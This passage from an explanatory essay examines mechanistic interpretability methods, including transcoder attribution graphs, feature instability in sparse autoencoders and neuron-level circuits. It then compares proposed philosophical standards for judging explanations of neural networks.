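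Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of arrows, so the researchers also prune it. Pruning the graph for another acronym to 236 nodes gave a completeness score of 0.87. The default pruning left 55 nodes and a score of 0.70, and pruning to 27 nodes lowered the score to 0.58. The researchers then group the remaining features by hand. For example, three features responded to the word "digital" in different contexts, but only the word's first letter mattered for the acronym, so they treated the three as one. They tried to automate this step, but no method produced all the groupings they needed.

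The labels on the features can also be wrong. For addition, the researchers could check every feature against all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, and they found many mistakes in the labels they had based on examples of text. For instance, they had labelled a feature for "6 plus 9" as one for any sum ending in 5. Labels are probably less reliable for something like refusals, where nobody can list every case.

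The graphs still predict some experiments fairly well. Across pairs of features, the influence in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the earlier feature from the original model. When the researchers made the same changes in the local replacement model and the original, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. The graphs are therefore more reliable for single steps than for long chains of steps.

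According to notes on the method in Knowledge Atlas, a third-party collection of summaries, about 25% of prompts give satisfying insight. This figure depends on what an analyst finds satisfying, and the published examples are presumably among the successes. On Lawler's view of idealised models, the successes can still provide understanding. An analyst can learn from the graph that Haiku handles the last digit of a sum partly separately from the sum's size, and check this on the original model, without believing that Haiku contains a transcoder.

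### Whether training finds the same features

Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that promotes this word in all of them. Each feature they found covered only some of the contexts. Larger transcoders divided the contexts more finely, a pattern known as feature splitting. In a related problem, feature absorption, a general feature stops activating on cases that a more specific feature covers. The general feature may then represent something like "US cities except New York and Los Angeles".

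Feature splitting shows that how finely the features divide a concept depends partly on the size of the dictionary, which the researcher chooses. The finer features may still be accurate, since "during" in a history book may well differ from "during" in a recipe. With absorption, a reader may assume that the feature for US cities is complete and wrongly conclude that the model doesn't treat New York as a US city.

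Patrick Leask and others argued in 2025 that the features of sparse autoencoders are not canonical units, meaning units that any good analysis of the network would have to use. According to Gerasimov and colleagues, Leask's group showed that features vary with dictionary size and that researchers can merge features from different dictionaries. This is good evidence against treating one dictionary as a list of a network's basic parts. It is weaker evidence that dictionaries conflict, because a dictionary with a purple feature and a dictionary with only red and blue features can describe the same point without disagreeing.

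Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained sparse autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the random seed, which determines the starting weights. The autoencoders learned substantially different sets of features, so dictionary size is not the only cause of such differences, and a feature may be in the dictionary by chance. Their result alone does not show whether the features that change are important, or whether different sets capture the same information.

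Gerasimov and colleagues investigated both questions by training 96 sparse autoencoders, each with 16,384 features and a different seed, on the activations of one layer of GPT-2. They counted a feature as reappearing in another run if that run had a feature whose direction was within about 46 degrees of its own. Two random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are nearly always close to a right angle, so a match within 46 degrees is unlikely to be chance. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Many features reappeared in nearly every run, a smaller group hardly ever did, and few were in between.

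The researchers then measured the damage from removing features, taking out four unstable features for every stable one because unstable features are less active. Removing the stable features still did much more harm, both to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions when it ran on the reconstructed activations. Unstable features also tended to respond to superficial things such as fragments of words. The word "substring" appeared in the automatically written explanations of 38.9% of the unstable features and 11.3% of the stable ones.

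The unstable features rarely reappeared individually, but together they covered much the same region of the space in every run. Similarly, two surveyors who map the same field using different axes will give each tree different coordinates. Much of the variation between seeds may come from such a difference in axes. If so, an analyst can say what information the region carries, but shouldn't treat the axes from one run as separate parts of the network.

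The stable features are better candidates for real parts, but reappearing in every run doesn't prove that they are real. In the colour example, a purple feature would probably reappear each time because the penalty favours it. The 75% figure comes from one layer of a small model, at one setting of the autoencoder.

Thomas Heap and others raised a different doubt by training sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights. These models have learned nothing, yet some of the resulting features had plausible automatically generated explanations. One possible reason is that the text itself contains structure that a random network largely preserves. A plausible label is therefore not enough to show that a feature reflects something the model has learned, though the result doesn't mean that the features of trained models are illusory.

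### One true decomposition

Many researchers would treat these findings as signs that their methods need improving. Williams and colleagues quote researchers who seek "the true, disentangled features" or hope to carve networks at their joints. They think this assumes, without argument, that a network has a single natural decomposition. Biologists don't look for one correct level between an ecosystem and a molecule. Williams and colleagues would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, and someone who wants to control a model's output may need a different one from someone who wants to detect deception. Feature splitting would then reflect a choice about level of detail and not necessarily a fault.

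The forum post *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* questions, on empirical grounds, whether networks represent practically all their features as directions. It presents the weaker hypothesis, that networks represent many features this way, as well supported, and the strong one as much more speculative, since finding many such directions doesn't show that there is nothing else. If the strong hypothesis is false, no dictionary of directions could list all of a network's features, however well researchers trained it.

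Williams and colleagues seem right about grain, and their view also suits the surveyors' axes, but it leaves less room for differences over causal steps. Ameisen and colleagues asked a model for the word that goes with Copenhagen as Croatia goes with Zagreb. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the graph contained a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features activating one another. The cross-layer transcoder reduced this chain to features at the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to follow, but if the original model does build up the signal step by step, the graph gets the causal steps wrong. Interrupting the chain halfway should then have an effect that the shorter graph doesn't predict. So the criteria Williams and colleagues propose can count against a decomposition, even if they don't leave only one.

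### Goodfire's case for neurons

Goodfire, which also removed the 18 neurons in the *Lion King* riddle, has recently argued for going back to neurons. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire proposes that many neurons that seem to respond to unrelated things are actually generalising repeatedly across related patterns. If he is right, researchers may have given up on neurons as units too quickly.

The largest test so far comes from Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*. They used ten million prompts to find groups of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that repeatedly had a strong influence on the same predictions, then tested the groups on another ten million. A group passed if removing it changed the prediction substantially, but removing almost all the other ordinary neurons in the same layers did not. Removing nearly all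 the neurons in those layers, including the group, also had to change the prediction, to check that the layers mattered.

One group of six neurons helps the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". Removing these neurons changed the probability of the model's preferred word by 0.42 on average, compared with an average original probability of 0.57. Keeping the six, along with four neurons that rank among the most influential on more than a fifth of all prompts, and removing the rest of the 86,016 neurons across six layers changed the probability by only 0.08. On prompts where the group had passed, removing any one of the six made almost no difference because the other five compensated.

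Overall, at least one group passed for at least one layer on 10.3% of the prompts. The share fell to 3.3% when a group had to account for at least twelve of the model's 32 layers. A group could pass on any subset of its layers, which gave it many chances, and a random baseline reached 3%. The successes were also mostly simple. A language model that sorted the groups attributed about half of the covered prompts to common phrases and the suppression of particular tokens, and only 2.9% to retrieval and computation.

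These results support using neurons to explain some behaviours, but not Goodfire's more general claim that neurons are good units throughout. They don't refute that claim either, because the method covers only the last position in each prompt and puts each neuron in one group at a time, so it could easily miss other groups.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that circuits made of neurons can be as small and as faithful as circuits made of sparse-autoencoder features, for example in subject-verb agreement. Ameisen and colleagues had found that transcoders clearly did better than neurons, but they kept neurons whose activity passed a threshold, whereas Arora's group chose neurons by their estimated effect on the behaviour. This difference may explain part of the disagreement, and it suggests that how researchers select units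 can matter as much as which units they use.

### Addition in different units

Several groups have studied how language models add, and each describes the process in different units. Sheridan Feucht and others searched Llama 3.1 8B for directions that control its answers to sums, and traced those directions to 28 neurons in one layer. The model uses some of the same neurons for questions about hours, months and weekdays. Shilov and colleagues checked whether their scoring method, which doesn't use those directions, would pick out the same neurons. Their 40 highest-scoring neurons in that layer included 17 of the 28 for addition and 14 of 15 for weekdays. Forty neurons chosen at random from the layer's 14,336 would usually include none.

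The transcoder features that Ameisen and colleagues found in Haiku broadly match neurons that another group identified in other models. In both accounts, the model combines rough estimates of size with rules about digits. In a third account, based on directions, language models place numbers on circles, as in the clock algorithm. Ameisen and colleagues think their features largely describe the same method in another form, although some important ones, such as a feature for numbers that start with 95, don't fit on a circle.

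This gives some hope that different decompositions will lead to the same explanation, but the studies covered different models and their results agree only approximately. A stricter test would make the same intervention in one model, changing its representation of the 6 in 36 + 59 by altering neurons, then transcoder features, then directions. If all three changes led to the same wrong answer, that would be better evidence of a shared mechanism than agreement on the correct answer, 95.

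## Standards proposed for explaining neural networks

To explain how a language model adds numbers, some researchers describe its neurons and others describe features or directions, but they have no agreed way to decide which descriptions are good enough. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several standards. Some require an explanation to identify real parts of the network and the causal steps between them, while others require only that it reliably answer questions chosen in advance.

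### Real parts and causal steps

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) propose in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that an explanation counts as mechanistic interpretability only if it is model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

A model-level explanation is about the network itself, not the product built around it. A chatbot also includes software that picks a word from the network's probabilities, and it may search the web or write out its reasoning before answering. An account based on that written reasoning is not model-level, even if it is useful. An ontic explanation refers only to things that exist. Saying that the aether pushed a pen off a desk is not an ontic explanation, because the aether doesn't exist. A causal-mechanistic explanation goes from cause to effect without gaps. It would explain why a heated metal rod got longer by saying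 that its atoms vibrate more and so move further apart, rather than by citing the law that all metals expand when heated. A falsifiable explanation makes predictions that could turn out to be wrong.

Some of the explanations in earlier sections would not meet all four conditions. The short equation for slow-firing nerve cells has no term for a channel, and the point molecules of the ideal gas, like the aether, do not exist. However, a printout of every multiplication in one run of a network meets all four. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call it the "straightforward explanation" and agree that it is typically not a good one.

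Their conditions rest on the claim that networks contain implicit explanations. A network that does well on new inputs must have learned regularities from its training data, and the structure that encodes these regularities explains what the network does. They call an ideal description of this structure the ur-explanation. An analyst's account is "explanatorily faithful" to the extent that its intermediate values match the network's at every layer. An account that matches only the outputs is "behaviourally faithful". For example, if a network uses the pizza algorithm, the clock algorithm would match its outputs but not its intermediate values.

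Calling this structure an explanation is odd. The pins in a lock account for which key opens it, but nobody would say the lock contains an explanation. The more important claim is that there is a definite structure for the analyst to describe correctly.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt the no-miracles argument for scientific realism, which says that the success of science would be a miracle if its best theories were far from the truth. They think, similarly, that if an explanation correctly predicts a network's activity layer by layer, including under intervention, it is probably close to the ur-explanation. They also conclude that the ur-explanation is unique, but the argument does little to support this. Sutter's group obtained perfect intervention scores on models with random weights, so success need not mean that an explanation is close to the truth when the analyst has enough freedom in reading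 the activations.

One proposed standard for features uses three criteria from Jacqueline Harding. The activity must carry information about a property, and the network must use that information. Copying the activity into a run where the property is absent must make the network more likely to act as if the property were present. The 12 neurons that mattered to questions about capital cities would fail, because their activity was nearly the same whatever the question.

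### Explanatory optimism

Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose a principle of explanatory optimism, because finding the right structure would not help if nobody could understand it. The strong form holds that people could understand everything important to an AI system's behaviour, given enough time, concise explanations and aids such as external memory. The weak form claims this only for most of the important behaviour. Both forms apply only to systems within some "explanatory complexity class", which Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave for others to define.

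They argue that mechanistic interpretability needs the principle, because a network might otherwise depend on "alien concepts" that nobody could translate into human terms, but they don't argue that the principle is true. Anyone who hopes to understand a whole system does seem to need it, but researchers explained how a network does modular addition without settling whether the principle is true.

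They also expect a suitable explanation to be short, with a length that grows more slowly than the number of parameters. This condition allows very different lengths. If the length grew with the square root of the number of parameters, an explanation of a model with a trillion parameters would have a million symbols, about as many as two novels. If it grew with the power 0.9, the explanation would have about 63 billion. Lillicrap and Kording argue that object recognition depends on countless separate facts, which is a reason to take the second possibility seriously.

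### Virtues for ranking explanations

Even the printout meets the four conditions, so ranking valid explanations requires a further standard. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) collects virtues from several philosophical traditions and defines most of them mathematically. For example, an explanation is accurate to the extent that it makes the data used to build it probable, and fruitful to the extent that it makes later data probable.

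Another virtue, co-explanation, measures how well an explanation connects observations. Suppose an explanation implies that a model will get two related questions either both right or both wrong, with equal probability. The probability of two right answers is then 1/2, whereas treating the questions separately would give 1/4. The score is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of these probabilities, which here is one bit.

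They also adopt the physicist David Deutsch's idea that a good explanation is hard to vary. In their version, it must be at a local maximum of

log(accuracy) − complexity

so that no small change improves the total. Suppose an analyst adds an exception to rescue a failed prediction. If the exception adds 10 bits of complexity and improves the fit by only 3, the explanation has got worse.

Which explanation counts as simpler depends on how one measures complexity. With sparse autoencoders, researchers usually count the active features. But picking out one feature takes 14 bits in a dictionary of 16,384 features and 10 bits in a dictionary of 1,024. Ignoring the features' strengths, three features from the large dictionary take 42 bits to describe and four from the small one take 40. The explanation from the large dictionary therefore uses fewer features but has a greater description length.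 Ayonrinde and Jaburi prefer description length as the measure here, but they consider it an open question how to measure the simplicity of explanations in general.

They find that work on circuits does poorly on unification and general laws, because researchers usually study one circuit at a time and have few principles for predicting which circuits a network will contain. They view compact proofs, a method Jaburi helped develop, more favourably.

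### Stated questions and measured error

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats an explanation as a simplified substitute for the network, used to answer questions about it. It proposes that researchers state which questions matter and how much, what forms of explanation they allow, and how they measure error. An explanation's score is its average error over the questions, such as the 0.25 for the two-switch circuit without neuron B. The task is identifiable if exactly one permitted explanation has the lowest error.

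Researchers should then report how large the lowest error is, how uncertain the result is and which other explanations fit equally well. They should also repeat the analysis on networks that can't contain the supposed mechanism. The paper shows why with BERT, an early language model. The researchers gave BERT random weights, so it had learned nothing, and ran it on 300 sentences from film reviews. They averaged the activations over each sentence and looked for signs of whether the review was positive.

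First, they correlated many summaries of the activations with the sentiment and marked every result with a p-value below 0.05. Several results met this threshold, as expected, since about five in every hundred such tests do so by chance. Correcting for the number of tests removes this kind of false positive. Then they trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the sentiment from the activations, and it did better than guessing.

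The probe's success is harder to dismiss, because the network's activity may contain information about sentiment. Even a random network gives each word its own pattern of activity, so the average of those patterns keeps some trace of the words in the sentence, and a word like "dreadful" suggests a bad review. But the probe's success does not show that the network works out the sentiment.

To avoid this mistake, researchers can run the same probe on many random networks. If k out of B random networks score at least as well as the trained one, the p-value is (k + 1)/(B + 1). With 7 out of 100, it is 8/101, or about 0.08. When the researchers tested a trained BERT this way, probes on every layer predicted sentiment much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 random versions. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than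 those on the random versions.

The test is useful, but a network with random weights is a weak comparison. The clock and pizza accounts would both pass easily on a network trained to add, so the test could not show which was right. The paper suggests other comparisons, such as partly trained networks, but these also mainly test whether the network has learned something relevant.

### Four kinds of failure

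The demonstration with BERT combines two kinds of failure. The uncorrected correlations are an estimation error, in which the result depends on chance through the sample of inputs or the random seed. The probe is a mismatch between measurement and claim, because it measures what someone can read from the activations while the claim is about what the network computes.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes these from misspecification, in which even the best permitted explanation fits poorly. An analyst who allowed only the clock formula for the pizza network would have this problem. The fourth kind is non-identifiability, which Méloux's group found in the small logic networks. More data can't make a task identifiable, though it may reduce estimation error.

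The paper gives a minimal example of non-identifiability. Two neurons, M and N, both copy an input that is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either neuron is 1. M alone, N alone and the pair each reproduce the output perfectly. A preference for small circuits excludes the pair, even though the pair is the complete account, and does not decide between M and N.

The researchers then add questions about interventions. Setting M to 1 when the input is 0 makes the network output 1, but the circuit that contains only N predicts 0, so it is ruled out. The matching question about N rules out the circuit that contains only M, leaving the circuit that contains both. When at least one permitted explanation fits perfectly, adding questions can reduce the number that do but never increase it. In a large network, however, nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the candidates.

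This standard permits many more kinds of explanation than the four conditions do, including a probe presented only as showing what information is present. It excludes claims that go beyond the stated questions. Analysts could still choose questions that favour their preferred explanation, but they would have to disclose the choice. The paper exempts exploratory work, which is meant to produce hypotheses rather than test them.

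### Coordinated methods

Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, focus more on how researchers arrive at an explanation. They criticise a "divide-and-conquer" approach to explainable AI, in which researchers choose a separate tool for each situation. One tool may highlight what influenced a classification, and another may show what a loan applicant would have had to change to get a different answer. They argue that no number of such results will show how a system works as a whole or what it will do in a new situation.

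CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, will classify an apple as a phone if someone sticks a label saying "phone" on it. Highlighting the label would show that it mattered but not why. Researchers found neurons inside the model that respond both to images and to text. This finding makes it possible to predict that other labels will cause similar mistakes.

Kästner and Crook recommend strategies from the life sciences, in which researchers break a behaviour into sub-functions, find the parts responsible for each, and try to rebuild the mechanism. Chris Olah and colleagues did this for neurons in Inception v1 that seemed to detect curves. They first generated the images that excited each neuron most, then checked its response to natural photographs. To check whether the neurons were recognising only a few particular curved objects, they tried artificial curves and found that changing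 the fill and colour made no difference. They also traced the connections through five layers, from edge filters to lines to curves. Finally, one of them set the weights of a similar circuit by hand, and it responded much as the original did.

By this standard, a circuit from one automatic search is still a hypothesis. The hand-built circuit shows that the steps the researchers described are enough to detect curves. It does not by itself show that the original uses those steps, but the other tests make that likely. Still, the circuit has only about 50,000 parameters, so it is weak evidence that researchers can understand a whole modern system. Kästner and Crook accept that the work is slow and may be worth doing only when the stakes are high. They expect findings to transfer between similar models. They also see little reason to fear alien concepts in these models, because scientists can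 invent new concepts when they need them.

### Evidence at several levels

In *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) object that many studies find a component that affects a behaviour and present it as the mechanism. For instance, researchers had located factual information in the middle layers of a GPT model, but later work showed that intervening there did not necessarily edit the facts effectively. Similarly, identifying the 18 neurons that affected the answer to the *Lion King* riddle only gives a location, and someone must still work out what those neurons compute.

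Vilas and colleagues want explanations at the three levels proposed by the neuroscientist David Marr: what a system computes and why, the algorithm it uses, and the parts that carry it out. Evidence at one level then limits what is plausible at the others. Neuroscientists long knew which brain circuits helped process speech, but they understood what each structure did only after proposing the computational steps involved.

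Researchers who start from a network's smallest parts, as many in interpretability recommend, still need theory to choose which units to study, which inputs to use and which behaviour counts as a response. Starting from a theory is also risky because several algorithms may fit the same evidence, as the small logic networks illustrate.

### Limits on what anyone can compute

Some standards may be impossible to meet in practice. GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads alone form 2¹⁴⁴ possible circuits, or about 2 × 10⁴³, so nobody can list and test them all as Méloux's group did with small networks. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2024), Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham proved that many versions of the search problem are intractable, including finding the smallest circuit that reproduces a network's behaviour. Under standard assumptions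 in computer science, this means no method can solve every case in a reasonable time as networks grow. Many versions stay hard even if an approximate answer is enough.

They also found more modest goals that are achievable. Suppose an analyst removes heads in a fixed order. The circuit works with none removed and fails with all removed, so at some point removing one more head must break it. She can find such a point among 144 heads in at most eight tests by repeatedly halving the range she searches. The circuit just before that point works and has at least one head it can't do without, but it could contain a hundred it doesn't need.

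The proofs concern the hardest cases of simple layered networks, so trained networks may often be easier. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite the work to support their point that automatic searches usually find only approximately optimal circuits. An approximate circuit may still be useful, but an analyst can rarely show that it is the smallest or that she has found every circuit that fits equally well.

### Idealised and deceptive explanations

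If analysts usually have to simplify, they need to know when simplifying is acceptable. In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022), Will Fleisher defends simplified explanations against the objection that many methods only rationalise a system's decisions, because they explain it with a second, simpler system that works differently. LIME, for example, fits a simple weighted sum to a system's behaviour on inputs close to the one whose decision is being explained.

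Fleisher thinks methods like LIME are idealised scientific models, which can give genuine understanding even though they misrepresent their targets. A straight line that approximates a curve can do the same. Near x = 3, the line 9 + 6(x − 3) is close to x². At 3.1 the line gives 9.6 and the curve 9.61, but at 6 the line gives 27 and the curve 36. Although nothing in the rule "multiply x by itself" corresponds to the line, someone who knows the line understands how a small change near 3 will affect the result.

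The ontic condition would exclude the line if an analyst presented it as part of the system. Ayonrinde and Jaburi classify explanations as "epistemic" if they use idealisations with no counterpart in reality, meaning that they help people predict or make sense of something without describing what is there. But much of the disagreement disappears if the analyst claims only that the system responds to small changes as the line predicts. That claim is true, so a factivist can accept it, as with the gas law.

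Emily Sullivan, who wrote with Khalifa about the gas law, agrees with Fleisher that falsehood alone is not the problem. But in *SIDEs* (2024) she argues that researchers have to check whether a method's distortions produce a successful idealisation or a deceptive explanation. An explanation can be deceptive in this sense without anyone intending to deceive. She finds that leading methods for ranking the importance of inputs, and for telling people what they could have changed to get a different result, are prone to such failures, and she suggests remedies.

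Physicists know roughly when a gas stops behaving ideally because they have measurements and better theories. Someone who receives a LIME explanation of a loan decision usually has neither. LIME's linear approximation is harmless if they know it holds only for applications similar to theirs, but it could mislead them badly if they take it for the bank's general rule.

### A circuit that fails on new inputs

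Suppose a control panel uses the two-switch network to light a lamp when exactly one of two doors is open. In all the recorded data, at most one door was open. An analyst who has only these data leaves out neuron B, since neuron A alone gives the right answer in every recorded case.

| Doors open | Network's output | Circuit's output | Network with B set to 1 | Circuit's prediction with B set to 1 |
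|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| One | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Both | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define explanatory faithfulness over a given set of inputs. While at most one door is open, B is always zero, so this circuit matches what the network does at each step, and a realist as well as a pragmatist could accept it. The circuit is unfaithful only over a set that includes inputs with both doors open.

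The virtues don't help the analyst see what is wrong with the circuit until it is too late. The circuit is simpler than the full account and fits the recorded data equally well. It also counts as hard to vary, because adding B would make it more complex without improving the fit. Only its lack of fruitfulness counts against it, and the analyst can't measure that without new data.

A pragmatist would judge the circuit by the questions it is meant to answer. If these cover only the network's outputs with at most one door open, the circuit makes no errors, and the analyst may report it with that restriction. If they include the effect of setting B to 1, the circuit is wrong even for familiar inputs, because with one door open it predicts 1 and the network gives −1. An intervention could therefore have exposed the omission before both doors were ever open, but a comparison with random networks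 probably would not have.

Asking what the lamp is for would also have helped. "Exactly one door" and "at least one door" fit the recorded data equally well, and anyone who noticed this would want to test the lamp with both doors open. On Sullivan's approach, leaving out B can be a legitimate idealisation for someone who knows that the doors never open together. It becomes deceptive if the doors can open together and an operator relies on it to predict what the lamp will do.

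Realists and pragmatists disagree about an explanation that predicts every output correctly but gets the steps wrong. A realist would call it false no matter how long it kept working. A pragmatist would object only if someone wanted to know about the steps, or about an intervention that depends on them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that a realist who wants the true algorithm still needs evidence that singles it out.

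### Uses that need a unique explanation

Someone who wants to predict a network's outputs on familiar inputs can use any accurate explanation, even if others fit equally well, as long as they can tell when the inputs have changed. Steering a model requires correct predictions about the intervention's effects, but two explanations that make the same predictions are equally useful. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that monitoring or steering may need less precision than guaranteeing safety. Even a guarantee doesn't require a unique explanation, because a compact proof is valid however many other explanations fit the network.

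Removing a behaviour requires a complete explanation of it. An analyst who wants to stop a model from giving dangerous instructions has to find every part that could produce them, including backups like those in GPT-2's circuit for choosing a name. A claim that a model has no hidden mechanism of some kind is similarly hard to support, because the mechanism may have been inactive in every test, as B was.

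A person refused a loan may want to know whether their postcode made a difference. If every explanation that fits the evidence implies that it did, it hardly matters that the explanations differ on which neurons were involved. If only some of them imply that it did, the bank would mislead the applicant by presenting one as the reason. Mahale's rule for filable claims would catch this if the bank ran enough analyses, but it would not show whether the postcode made a difference.

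Researchers who claim to know how a network produces its answers need the strongest evidence. They have to rule out rival explanations, such as the pizza algorithm, but not descriptions that differ only in wording or in how finely they divide the network. For modular addition, they could do this with tests on which the clock and pizza algorithms gave different results. For most behaviours of large models, nobody has yet listed the rival explanations.
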